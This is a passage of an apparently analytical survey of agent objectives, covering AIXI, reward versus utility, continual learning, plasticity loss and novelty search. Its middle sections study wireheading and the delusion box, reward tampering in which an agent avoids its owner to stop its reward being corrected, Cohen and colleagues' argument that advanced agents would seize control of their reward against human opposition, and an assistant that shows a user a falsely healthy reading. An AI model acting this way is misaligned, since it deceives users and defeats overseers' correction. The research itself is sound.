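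The robot will also never find out that it is wrong. Both possibilities predict the same observations as long as it stays in the store, so the 91% never changes. It reasons correctly from its prior, but it would have to leave the store to correct its mistake.

Leike and Hutter show that a suitable reference machine can make AIXI follow any computable policy, as long as the policy's expected reward doesn't fall too close to zero. So if we score agents using one machine, an AIXI built on another can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. For any computable policy, including doing nothing, some machine also gives a score arbitrarily close to the maximum. If the agent has a finite lifetime, some machine gives all policies the same score.

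Legg and Hutter's reassurance about reference machines holds for prediction. A program that predicts the next number in a sequence sees the right answer whatever it guessed, so evidence eventually overcomes a bad prior, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter describe an AIXI agent that gets a reward for each binary digit it predicts correctly. With a dogmatic prior, it can end up getting only a third of the digits right, while random guessing would get half.

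Nobody has a good definition of a natural machine, so it is hard to rule these machines out as contrived, though Leike and Hutter agree that they should count as unnatural. Markus Müller tried to find an average over all machines, but found that no suitable average exists. One could require a short translator to and from a standard machine, but someone would still have to choose the standard machine. The requirement also might not exclude much. For a dogmatic prior like the robot's, the bad machine needs at most four extra bits to run the standard machine's programs.

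The theorems show that the score isn't objective, though they concern the worst case and don't show that a typical reference machine gives an absurd AIXI. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory of intelligence", dependent on the choice of machine. Scoring agents by reward therefore still involves the problem of choosing weights, as scoring them by unseen tasks does.

Making the agent explore more helps. An agent called BayesExp approaches the best achievable value on average, whichever universal Turing machine it uses, but it has to take actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. The standard it meets is also weaker than it sounds, because an agent can satisfy it by entering a trap where no policy gets much reward.

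### When the reward changes

Silver and colleagues consider an agent that stays in one environment. The strongest objection to them is that an agent trained on one reward has no basis for choosing its actions when the reward changes. For example, a robot might be rewarded for charging for years, until its owner starts rewarding it for time in the workshop instead. The robot has learned an excellent policy for charging, but charging no longer earns it any reward.

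*Scalar reward is not enough* recommends giving the agent a list of separate rewards, such as one for charging and one for time in the workshop. The agent can follow the policy that suits its current priorities while it learns about other combinations of rewards in the background. When the priorities change, it can switch almost at once. This works well as long as the owner's new wish is a combination of rewards already on the list.

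The reply to Silver and colleagues also cites animals as evidence. Evolution selects for reproduction alone, but an animal has many drives, which work on different time scales. Pain needs an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours or days. This is good evidence that a squirrel isn't driven by one signal, but weaker evidence against the hypothesis, because selection for a single objective produced the squirrel and all its drives. But that took an enormous number of lifetimes, and a designer would like an agent to do it in one.

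Silver and colleagues had an answer to the main objection before their critics made it. They describe a fruit-eating animal that may come across a new tree every day, and may also be injured, suffer a drought or meet an invasive species. The animal seeks the same reward throughout, but the way to get it keeps changing, and the animal has to switch between subgoals such as foraging, fighting and fleeing. A rich environment already contains the sort of change the critics have in mind.

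The same answer applies to the robot. Suppose a lamp is green when the owner wants it to charge and blue when he wants it in the workshop, and the lamp has changed hundreds of times. A robot that ignores the lamp loses reward, so a robot trained to maximise reward learns to respond to it. The owner's change of mind is another event in the environment. Even if the lamp turns red for the first time, the robot receives rewards that it can learn from. If it has a world model, a set of predictions about how the world responds to its actions, it can already reach every room and only needs to find out which one now earns reward.

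So "no basis for adapting" is too strong, but whether an agent can adapt depends on what kinds of change it has experienced. Droughts prepare a squirrel to find food in new ways, but nothing in its life prepares it to want pebbles instead. A robot whose owner has rewarded only charging for ten years is similarly unprepared for a new goal. One reward may be enough if the robot's experience includes many changes in what earns it, but arranging those changes closely resembles training the robot on many tasks.

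### Rewards from experience

David Silver and Sutton have since moved closer to their critics' position. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that AI systems trained on human data can't go far beyond what humans already know, and that future agents should learn mainly from long streams of their own experience. Its example is AlphaProof, a program that trained on about a hundred thousand formal proofs created by humans and then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker. It became the first program to win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

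Silver and Sutton also want rewards to measure what an action actually led to, and they call such rewards grounded. If an expert marks a cake recipe just by reading it, the agent can't discover any recipe that the expert would fail to appreciate. For a grounded reward, someone would bake the cake and report whether it tasted good. Other examples include exam results for a language tutor and carbon dioxide levels for an agent that works on global warming.

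Both men have founded companies to pursue this approach. Silver left Google DeepMind and started Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that the company intends to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab, which aims to build agents that learn continually from their own experience.

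Sutton's basic view has hardly changed. In an interview on AIhub, he called intelligence "just the computational part of the ability to achieve goals", and agreed it was "not unfair" to summarise his view as saying that an agent maximising reward in a general enough setting would become generally intelligent. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he said that "having a goal is a central part of the mind". He is probably right that an agent needs some standard of doing better to learn from experience. But a request to go to the workshop is a goal too, so this doesn't favour maximising a reward signal over solving unseen tasks.

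The role of the single reward has changed. Silver and Sutton now write that pursuing one doesn't appear, on the surface, to give people a general-purpose AI that they can steer towards whatever they want. They sketch a solution in which a neural network computes the reward from the agent's interactions with the user and the environment. The reward might combine the user's heart rate, sleep and step count if she asks to get fitter, or be her exam results if she asks for help with Spanish. Her feedback then adjusts the network so that it gets better at choosing signals.

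This is a large concession, because the agent has many signals available and turns to different ones when the user wants something new. That is close to what *Scalar reward is not enough* argued for, although the network still outputs one number. The Spanish example is hard to distinguish from a task with a test of success. Silver and Sutton point out that one can still describe the whole arrangement as maximising a single reward, the user's feedback, with the mixture of heart rate and sleep as an inner reward that serves it.

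They think this would also make mistakes easier to fix. If an agent's reward were the number of paperclips it made, signs of human concern could lead to a change in the reward before the agent used up the Earth's resources. They admit that this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment. The correction depends on people noticing that something is wrong, and their feedback is only another signal, so it can mislead. For example, a user may be pleased with a health assistant that shows her a lower heart rate than she really has.

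## The case for valuing states of the world

A health assistant that shows its user a heart rate healthier than her real one raises its reward signal without improving her health. Some theorists conclude that the agent should aim at the condition of the world and treat signals only as evidence about it. They usually use the term "utility function" for a function that assigns a value to each state of the world. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, for example, sets aside reward maximisers in discussing advanced AI, partly because they may hijack their own reward. It assumes agents with a utility function that "encodes value for states of affairs".

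### The photograph on the lens

Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 for every step in which its camera shows a clean floor. The floor is dirty, and cleaning it takes 10 steps. The robot also has a photograph of a clean floor, which it can tape over the lens in one step. Assume the photograph stays in place and the floor stays clean once it has been cleaned.

With a discount factor of 0.9, an endless run of 1s is worth 10 at the moment it starts. The photograph is therefore worth 0.9 × 10 = 9.0, and cleaning is worth 0.9¹⁰ × 10 = 3.5. A second robot assigns a value of 1 to every step in which the floor is clean, whatever the camera shows.

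| Plan | Robot that values the signal | Robot that values the floor |
|---|---|---|
| Tape the photograph over the lens | 9.0 | 0 |
| Clean the floor | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Making the first robot more patient doesn't change its choice. With a discount factor of 0.99, the photograph is worth 99 and cleaning is worth 90. The robot would clean if taping took longer than cleaning, or if it doubted that the photograph would work. The owner could hide the tape, but the robot might find another way to cover the lens. Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolating or encrypting the reward process to keep working as agents become more capable.

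This behaviour is called wireheading, after a 1954 experiment in which rats neglected food and sleep to press a button that stimulated their brains' pleasure centre. *AIXIjs* (2017), which includes a software demonstration of wireheading, describes it as "almost by definition" the rational choice for an agent that aims to maximise reward.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes wireheading from exploiting a badly chosen reward. Suppose a cleaning robot is rewarded when its camera sees no dirt. If the camera sees only the middle of the room and the robot sweeps the dirt into the corners, the camera is working properly but the designer has chosen a poor measure, which a second camera would fix. A robot that tapes photographs over the lens is wireheading, and a second camera would not stop it because it could cover that one too. The designer has to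 make this robot unable to control its reward or give it no reason to try.

### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes a general version of the photograph, called the delusion box, which sits between the environment and the agent. The environment produces an observation o, the agent supplies a program d, and the agent sees d(o). At first d changes nothing, but the agent can replace it with any program, such as one that replaces every camera frame with an image of a clean floor.

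An agent that maximises reward will use the box to give itself a reward of 1 at every step if it is confident enough that the box exists. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and let r be its average reward per step without using the box. Using the box gives an expected reward of at least P per step. Not using it gives at most P × r + (1 − P), if we generously assume that the agent would earn full reward in a world with no box. So the agent will use the box once P is above 1/(2 − r), which is 67% if r is 0.5 and 91% if r is 0.9. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to reach the confidence it needs.

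"Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents" argues that an agent with a goal but no reward signal will also use the delusion box, a device that lets an agent alter its own observations. The agent's goal is a condition on its observations, and the box can often produce the right ones faster than doing the task would. This is a problem for people who would rather judge agents by unseen tasks, because every task has a test of success. If the test relies on a robot's camera, a photograph of the finished task held in front of the camera will pass it.

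An agent that tries to predict its observations will also use the box, to make them predictable. Of the four agents Ring and Orseau consider, only the one that seeks knowledge avoids using the box constantly, because it can't learn about the world from observations it has made up. They suggest that such an agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, but seeking knowledge alone would not give a robot a reason to clean the floor.

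Ring and Orseau also consider agents whose code the environment can change. In a simplified case, the best reward-maximising agent behaves exactly like one whose only purpose is to keep its code intact. The box already guarantees the reward-maximising agent full reward, so it can lose reward only if its code changes and it no longer uses the box properly.

### Utility from a model of the world

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) proposes that an agent should calculate utility by first inferring a model of its environment from its actions and observations, and then valuing the states in that model. For example, he can't see his dogs, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges from this that they are reasonably happy. Because he cares about the dogs, he has a reason to avoid delusions that would stop him from knowing how they are.

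His formula is:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u(h, z)

Here h is the history of actions and observations, q is the model the agent has learned, and z is a possible sequence of hidden states. If the robot is 90% sure that the floor is clean, and a clean floor is worth 1, its utility is 0.9. Taping up the photograph doesn't raise this number, because the history includes the taping as well as the picture, and the model predicts that the camera will now show a clean floor whether or not the floor is clean.

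Hibbard tests the idea on an environment with three switches. The agent can see two of them and scores 1 whenever it correctly guesses the third, which copies the first switch one step later. At each step, the first switch has a 1% chance of doing the opposite of what the environment's rules predict. An agent that has learned the rules and keeps observing the switches is always right. If it overwrote its observations, it would be right 99% of the time at first, but its accuracy would drift towards 50%, so it leaves its observations alone.

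This result depends on the world being partly unpredictable. In a fully predictable world, an agent that had learned the rules would gain nothing more from observing, and so would have no particular reason to keep doing it. Hibbard also argues from examples and doesn't prove the result for a broad class of agents.

### Judging the future by today's values

An agent could also change the reward function itself. Some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run any code by making certain moves, and a capable agent could use this bug to set its own score. Everitt and colleagues call it reward tampering whether an agent interferes with the input to the reward function, as with the photograph, or with the function or its output, as in Super Mario.

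Their main remedy for the second kind, which they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber, is for the agent to simulate possible futures and score each with its current reward function. Suppose the robot considers rewriting its reward function so that dirty floors earn the maximum reward. Its current function gives that future a 0 because the floor is still dirty.

In their example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area on a grid. The owner wants diamonds, but the agent's initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The owner corrects the function if the agent passes by, and the agent can also change it by standing on certain squares.

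| Agent | What it does about its reward function | What it collects |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises the reward it receives | Changes it to reward both | Rocks and diamonds |
| Uses its present function and plans for the effects of a change | Avoids the owner | Rocks |
| Uses its present function and ignores the effects of a change | Lets the owner correct it | Diamonds |
| Tries to learn what the owner wants | Goes to the owner as soon as possible, if it trusts the correction | Diamonds |

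The second agent has no incentive to cheat, but it protects a mistake because it foresees that a corrected version of itself would stop collecting rocks, which is a loss under its present function. The third agent plans as if its present function will govern everything it does later, so it has no reason to prevent a correction or to cause one.

These results assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that it values states of the world rather than future versions of itself. The first assumption fails if others can read the function, because an agent might then change it to convince them that it will cooperate. The result for the second agent also assumes that the function carries no information about how the world will change.

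Judging futures by the present reward function doesn't solve the problem of the photograph if that function scores camera frames, because a future full of photographs would still get the highest score. Everitt and colleagues therefore combine this approach with Hibbard's idea and have the function score the agent's beliefs about the world, which it must then interpret correctly. The researchers also acknowledge that an agent with no reason to tamper may still have a bad reward function.

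### Learning what to value

Where does the utility function come from? Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) starts from the complaint that maximising expected reward doesn't match human goals. He proposes an agent that is unsure which utility function is right and learns about it from experience. In simplified form, it values an action a like this:

V(a) = Σ P(h | a) × Σ P(U | h) × U(h)

For each history h that might follow, the agent asks how probable each utility function U would then be, and averages their verdicts.

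Suppose a robot assigns equal probability to its owner wanting the kitchen or the hall cleaned. Cleaning the right room is worth 1 and cleaning the wrong one 0. If the robot picks a room now, the expected value is 0.5. If it spends one step asking, it will clean the right room a step later, which is worth 0.9.

To get the 0.9, the robot has to judge the plan by what it will believe after hearing the answer. Its present beliefs give each room only an even chance of being the right one, so if it judged by those, asking first would look worth 0.45 and it wouldn't ask. *Value learners and wireheading* makes this point about a drone that delivers sandwiches.

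P(U | h) is a fixed rule about what counts as evidence. A good rule gives no weight to an answer that the robot forged, so the robot would gain nothing by forging one that names the easier room. But such a rule is hard to write. Everitt and colleagues point out that the agent can't learn it from data, because it never observes the reward its designer intended. Everitt and Hutter suggest treating reward as evidence about the utility function and limiting the agent's actions by a condition on its beliefs, so that nobody has to list every form of cheating.

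Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that the problem goes deeper. If a robot gets a large reward when the floor is clean, it may conclude that the goal is a clean floor or that the goal is the reward itself. Ordinary experience fits both, and no observation can refute the second. They argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would therefore try to take control of its reward, given six assumptions:

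1. The agent is at least as good as a human at thinking of hypotheses about its environment, including where its reward comes from.
2. It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally.
3. It has no strong initial bias against the hypothesis that the signal is the goal.
4. A test to separate the two hypotheses is cheap according to both of them.
5. If no theoretical argument could rule out some achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
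6. The agent can probably beat a less capable opponent, such as people trying to stop it, if winning is possible.

The camera example shows how the second and fourth assumptions work. Suppose the robot tapes up the photograph to see what happens, and can remove it in one step. If the signal is the goal, the robot collects 9.0. If the floor is the goal, the photograph adds nothing and the robot starts cleaning two steps late, so it collects 2.8 instead of 3.5. The test is worth trying if the robot assigns a probability above about 11% to the signal being the goal.

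Whether the third assumption holds depends on the agent's experience. A program that has only ever seen chessboards may find it much simpler to suppose that reward comes from winning than that it comes from a memory cell in a computer. A household robot has to understand cameras and people anyway, so the signal hypothesis adds little complexity to its model of the world. The fourth assumption fails for an agent that plans only a few steps ahead, because even a short test takes up much of the time it plans for.

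Some researchers object that reward shapes an agent during training without becoming its goal. A person can predict that a drug would feel wonderful and still refuse it because it would change what she cares about. This is a good reason not to assume that every trained agent pursues reward. It is less reassuring about an agent that must learn a new goal from feedback as it acts, because that agent has to work out what raises its score to do well.

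*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) proposes an agent that values each plan by its worst result under any hypothesis the agent takes seriously. The photograph is worth 9.0 or 0, so the agent counts it as 0. Cleaning is worth 3.5 either way, so the agent cleans and never runs the test. This works only if the agent takes the floor hypothesis seriously from the start, and the same caution could deter it from useful actions it has never tried.

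The argument applies to a value learner like Dewey's but not to an agent whose utility function is fixed from the start, because that agent gets no message about its goal that it could intercept. Designers therefore have to either write down what matters in advance or let the agent learn it from signals, which brings back much of the original problem.

### When the distinction matters

As with the jammed sensor, a reward based on the robot's whole history can avoid the trouble with the photograph. *Utility versus Reward function* shows how to convert a reward for histories into a utility for worlds, or the reverse, without changing which policy is best, provided the number of steps is fixed. For example, the owner could give the robot a single reward, on the last step, based on how clean the floor probably is given everything the robot has seen and done.

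The choice between the two kinds of function therefore matters less than what the reward depends on and whether the agent can interfere with it. But the two are equivalent only for an agent that calculates every probability perfectly, which no real robot or owner can do.

If the agent may run forever, every bounded, discounted reward function has a matching utility function, but some utility functions have no matching reward function of the kind the post constructs. Suppose an outcome has utility 1 if the robot presses only button A forever, and 0 if it ever presses B. The post's method rewards the robot for changes in expected utility, calculated by assuming that the robot will follow some default policy from then on. If the default is to press B, the expected utility is always 0, so the robot never gets a reward, even if it presses A every time.

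The post recommends utility functions when the designer knows which outcomes are best, and reward functions when she knows which actions are good but not what outcome they should produce. For example, it is easy to name a clean floor as the desired outcome, but harder to say what the world should look like after a good conversation.

### Three objections

The first objection is that an agent never sees the state of the world, so it ends up valuing its own beliefs. Hibbard makes the good reply that an agent that values the state of the floor wants accurate beliefs about it, and so has a reason to protect its camera. But Everitt and colleagues note that if nothing in the agent's history reveals whether it is making progress, its beliefs can't reveal it either.

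The agent's beliefs may also be wrong. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, a note defending Hibbard's approach, replies that an agent with an inaccurate model will have simpler and more serious failures first. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while drying his hair. This reply holds for large errors, but a robot could navigate a house perfectly and still believe that a rug removes the dirt under it.

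A second difficulty is that the agent's concepts may change. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are no longer basic or clearly defined objects, it is unclear what it should try to do. He calls this an ontological crisis, an ontology being the set of things and states that a model contains. A cleaning robot would face a smaller crisis if it learned about bacteria and had to decide whether a shiny floor covered in them was clean.

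An agent that values only its observations avoids the crisis, because its possible observations stay the same when its theory changes. De Blanc rejects this solution because people who build agents care about changes in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for them. He proposes translating the old values into the new model. A function φ gives the probability that each new state corresponds to each old one, and is chosen to make the two models' predictions agree as closely as possible. The value of a new state is then the average value of the old states, weighted by these probabilities.

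De Blanc tries this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor and discovers that the corridor has five squares, not four as it had believed. The best translation his program found gives the right-hand end a value of 1 and every other square 0, as most people would expect. The middle square matches the second and third of the old squares about equally. If the agent had wanted to stand on the second square from the left, the new second square would be worth 1 and the middle one about 0.5, and it isn't obvious that the designer would have wanted this. De Blanc says that the method is ad hoc and impractical for large models, so it only begins to answer the objection.

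The replies to the third objection are the weakest. Few people could write a utility function for the internal concepts of a system much more capable than themselves, so the agent will have to learn one from examples. It will then search for plans to which the learned function assigns high values, and this search will tend to find the function's mistakes. Suppose the function assigns the correct values to 999 of 1,000 plans, the highest being 10, but assigns 20 to the remaining plan, which is worthless. An agent that maximises the function will always pick the worthless plan, which an agent choosing at random would pick only about one time in 1,000.

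Designers can penalise plans that stray far from familiar behaviour, but this rules out good plans as well. They can also correct the function with new examples when it goes wrong, though this helps only if the examples cover the mistakes that the agent's search would find. A learned function may improve along with the rest of the agent, since the same methods train both. But a better planner also searches more plans, so the function has to become more reliable just to stay as safe as it was.

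## The case for adaptation without a final solution

An agent that solves tasks, collects reward or values world states could in principle finish learning. Once it has the best policy for its target, its designer can freeze it. Some researchers think a general agent should never finish learning, because it will keep encountering reasons to change.

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) identify the second dogma as the habit of treating learning as finding a solution. They trace it to the Markov decision process, which always has at least one best policy that never needs to change. Researchers who start from this model naturally look for algorithms that settle on that policy. A program that learns backgammon, for example, plays a vast number of games, reaches the best play it can, and stops learning. *Three Dogmas* recommends studying agents that keep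 improving instead, but does not say how to measure improvement when there is no solution to compare an agent with.

The complaint that learning is treated as a search for a final solution applies more to researchers' habits than to the goals of maximising reward or solving unseen tasks. "Three Dogmas" quotes Sutton and Barto's remark that an agent can always try to increase its reward without ever reaching the maximum. An agent that gets a new task every day doesn't run out of things to learn either. That leaves the question of when the best agent would have to keep learning.

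### Two levers

Suppose a robot can pull one of two levers at each step. One lever gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, and the rewards swap with probability 0.1 at each step. The robot sees only the reward from the lever it pulled.

If the robot always pulls the same lever, its average reward is 0.5. If it stays with a lever after a win and switches after a loss, its average is 0.9. This works because the robot can tell from each result which lever was being rewarded, and that lever is still rewarded at the next step nine times in ten. No rule does better, because the robot can't predict when a swap will happen.

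This robot never stops changing levers, which seems to be what critics of final solutions want, but a sceptic can reply that it had a solution from the start. Its policy, "pull the lever that last gave a reward", is fixed, needs only a tiny memory, and works as well at step 2 as at step 2,000,000.

*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) defines continual learning relative to a set of base behaviours chosen by the designer, called an agent basis. A learning rule picks one base behaviour after each history, so the agent's behaviour is a series of switches between them. The agent stops learning if, after some history that could occur, it acts like one base behaviour for ever. If this can't happen, it is a continual learner relative to that basis. Continual reinforcement learning is the setting in which all the best agents are continual learners.

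Suppose the base behaviours are "always left" and "always right". There will always be another swap, so a robot that settled on either would drop to 0.5. The best robots therefore all keep switching, and the lever game counts as continual reinforcement learning. If the designer adds "pull the lever that last gave a reward" to the base behaviours, the same robot is settled from the start, and the game no longer counts as continual reinforcement learning.

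Abel and colleagues also ran a larger version with ten grid worlds that had different walls and rewards. At each step, there was a 0.001 probability that the world would change, and the agent was not told when it did. They compared two forms of Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action leads to. One always adjusted its estimates by the same proportion in response to new experience, while the other gradually stopped adjusting them. The one that kept adjusting earned more on average over 250 runs, a result they call unsurprising.

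The dependence on a basis could make the definition empty. Abel and colleagues prove that, apart from a special case, every continual problem stops being continual under some other basis. They conjecture that any definition of learning and convergence needs a similarly arbitrary reference point, but argue that the choice is less arbitrary in practice because designers are limited in what they can build. With a neural network of a given size, for example, each setting of its weights is a base behaviour, and the training algorithm switches between them.

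The practical argument is convincing, but whether an agent keeps learning depends partly on how we describe it. A language model with frozen weights has stopped learning if we take the base behaviours to be settings of the weights, but it may still be learning as it reads a long conversation if we take them to be fixed ways of replying. And since Abel and colleagues define an agent as a function from histories to actions, even the most adaptable agent is a fixed function of its whole history. So we can only say that an agent must keep learning if we specify what it can't store or compute.

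### A small agent in a large world

Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, build such limits into the target. Their agent should maximise its average reward over an unlimited future, using a limited amount of computation at each step:

Maximise E[ (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) / T ] as T grows without limit, within a fixed computing budget per step.

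They give the example of an agent that predicts electricity prices, which follow one pattern in one season and another in the next. A large network can learn both patterns and then stop learning. A small network with room for only one has to relearn each pattern when its season returns, even though the patterns never change. People do the same when they relearn how to fill in a tax form each year.

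Under this target, forgetting is harmless if the information won't be useful again, or if the agent can relearn it quickly. Slow learning reduces average reward, because the agent loses reward after every change. In the lever game, a robot that waits for two losses in a row before switching averages 0.83 instead of 0.9. But no finite stretch of poor performance affects the long-run average. A robot that pulls only the left lever for its first 10,000 steps and then plays perfectly still averages 0.9. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, though they suspect it matters less for agents with limited capacity.

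Their target is still a reward to maximise, but unlike ordinary reward maximisation, their approach assumes that the agent is too small to learn its world once and for all. *Continual (Never-Ending) Reinforcement Learning*, a McGill University lecture, raises the question of whether researchers who think this way are handicapping themselves, since AI has often advanced by using more computing power. A bigger computer would let an agent finish the electricity problem, but it may not help as much in a world full of other agents whose computers are growing too.

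Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue in *Position* that most agents in real use, unlike a checkers program that has provably solved the game, have reason to go on learning. They say that agents which still receive a reliable reward signal should learn from it. Their examples include Cursor Tab, a tool that suggests code to programmers and retrains on users' reactions every two hours or less. It made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Lyft's system for matching drivers with passengers, which learns as it runs, brought in over $30 million a year in extra revenue.

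These results show that learning during use can be worthwhile. They are weaker evidence that learning must never end, because frequent retraining could produce much of the same benefit. Behdin and colleagues accept that retraining counts as continual learning when the agent itself decides when to do it. They also consider the objection that a fixed policy is safer because engineers can test it thoroughly before release, and reply that such a policy becomes less safe as the world changes. That is true, but engineers would also need to retest a policy that changes every two hours each time it changes.

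### Four foundations to replace

Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, want to change more than the target. They identify four foundations of reinforcement learning that they think work against continual learning, and propose replacements:

| Traditional foundation | Replacement |
|---|---|
| The environment is a Markov decision process | The environment is a history process |
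| The goal is a finished product, such as an optimal policy | The goal is good behaviour in response to experience |
| The measure is the expected sum of rewards | The measure is hindsight rationality |
| Benchmarks restart after each episode | Benchmarks have no resets and no clear Markov state |

The old foundations support one another, so it is hard to replace only one. A researcher who wants an optimal policy needs an environment that has one, so they return to the Markov decision process. Benchmarks that restart then make it easy to measure how good the policy is.

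In a history process, the next observation can depend on everything the agent has seen and done, and no situation has to occur twice. Bowling and Elelimy particularly dislike ergodicity assumptions, which roughly guarantee that an agent can return to situations it has left. They are right that a real robot can't always do this, but the assumptions don't rule out continual learning, as *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) argues mathematically. In the lever game, for example, the best robot never settles on a lever, even though both arrangements keep recurring.

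Without restarts, nobody can run an agent many times from the same starting point and average its returns. Bowling and Elelimy instead ask whether the agent would have done better to change its policy in some systematic way, which they call a deviation. They compare two returns from each history hₜ that the agent actually reached:

Deviation regret = average over t of [ expected return from hₜ with the deviation − expected return from hₜ without it ]

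Both returns discount later rewards and cover a limited number of steps. An agent is hindsight rational if, in every environment, it has no such regret in the long run for any deviation on a chosen list.

An agent's regret depends on which deviations are on the list. If we look only one step ahead, the robot that always pulls the left lever has a regret of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for not always pulling the right lever, but 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 for not pulling the lever that paid last. If the list contains only deviations to a fixed lever, an agent can have no regret in this game and still earn little more than half of what it could. So the designer has to choose a list of deviations, much as Abel and colleagues' designer has to choose a basis.

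Bowling and Elelimy say that an agent can use its own experience to estimate what a deviation would have earned, if it acts randomly enough. It does this by giving more weight to the actions that the deviation would have made more likely. They deliberately judge a deviation only from the situations the agent was really in, although deviating would also have led it into different ones.

Suppose a robot falls down the stairs and can't get up. Its deviation regret is then zero at every later step, because no policy would help it. A robot that stays upstairs and sometimes takes a slow route to the charger has more regret, though any owner would prefer that robot. Deviation regret tests whether an agent is making good use of its situation, but people also want an agent to avoid bad situations. Bowling and Elelimy concede that the measure can't rank all agents and that leaderboards may still need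 expected return.

### Networks that lose the ability to learn

A neural network may not keep learning indefinitely just because its training is left switched on. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), networks had to tell apart one pair of image classes after another, such as cats and houses, then stop signs and school buses. They classified up to 88% of test images correctly on the early pairs. By the 2,000th pair, they did little better than a linear network, which is about the simplest kind, and some did worse, although the pairs had not become harder. This decline in the ability to learn new things is called loss of plasticity, and it is distinct from forgetting old ones.

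Dohare and colleagues found the same problem in a simulated ant that learned to walk by reward. When the friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps, a standard algorithm worked until the first change and then did worse and worse. With constant friction, its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant failed in every episode. Penalising large weights helped in many cases, as did continual backpropagation, which keeps resetting a tiny share of the network's least-used units to random values.

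Liu and Mou (2026) conclude in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* that the usual benchmarks may exaggerate loss of plasticity because their tasks change abruptly. They trained a network to memorise successive sets of random labels for handwritten digits. Its training accuracy fell from 100% to chance level after 50 sets when the labels changed abruptly, but stayed close to perfect when each set blended into the next in small steps.

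Making changes gradual can't fully solve the problem, since the ant failed even on an unchanging floor. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, found a milder loss of plasticity in language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. They trained the models on eight languages in turn and measured how quickly a copy learned Vietnamese after each round. Every model eventually learned it more slowly. Three of the smaller models also did so when trained on a steady mixture of the eight languages, without abrupt changes.

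Larger models kept their ability to learn for longer. According to the formula that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted, a model with ten times as many parameters keeps this ability about 6.7 times as long. For a model with a billion parameters, the formula predicts a loss of the ability after 1.8 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. The researchers found no single cause. In one model, more than 95% of the units in one layer had become nearly inactive, but the model with the most severe loss showed no steady increase in such units.

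These experiments weaken the assumption that an agent trained on enough tasks will remain good at learning new ones. An agent with frozen weights can avoid the problem by adapting through its memory, as the lever robot does, but only as far as its memory allows. Because the experiments concern the tools, they don't settle whether a general agent should keep learning for ever.

### Searching without an objective

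Continual reinforcement learning still uses reward to determine which changes are improvements. Novelty search, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley developed, drops the objective. It comes from evolutionary computation, in which a program repeatedly selects candidates from a population and varies them. Novelty search keeps the candidates that behave most differently from those already found, rather than those that come closest to a goal.

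Suppose a charger is just behind a wall, and the only way round begins by leading away from it. A search that rewards closeness to the charger will favour robots that drive up to the wall and stay there. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, call this deception. Once novelty search has produced plenty of robots that stop at the wall, it favours robots that end up elsewhere, and some of these may find the way round. In Lehman and Stanley's experiments on mazes and two-legged walking, novelty search significantly outperformed searching for the objective. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* adds that the problem gets worse for ambitious goals, because early progress towards them is harder to recognise.

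The usual measure of novelty is the average distance to the nearest behaviours on record. Suppose the recorded robots stopped 2, 3 and 4 metres along a corridor, and the search compares each new robot with its two nearest neighbours. A robot that stops at 9 metres scores (5 + 6)/2 = 5.5, while one that stops at 3.5 metres scores 0.5.

Novelty search requires somebody to decide which differences in behaviour count, such as where a robot stops rather than how much noise it makes. *Agent Spaces* (2021) argues that the results therefore depend on the practitioner's beliefs. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) reports that the method "becomes lost in unrestricted domains", and adds a person to help choose. A varied population also needn't contain any adaptable individuals. In the maze experiments of *Curiosity Search*, ordinary novelty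 search produced specialists, whereas rewarding each robot for doing new things within its own lifetime produced generalists.

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, try to say more exactly which novelty is worth having. They imagine an observer who watches a system produce a series of items, such as aircraft designs, and tries to predict later ones. Let L(t, T) be the observer's expected error about item T after seeing the first t items. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

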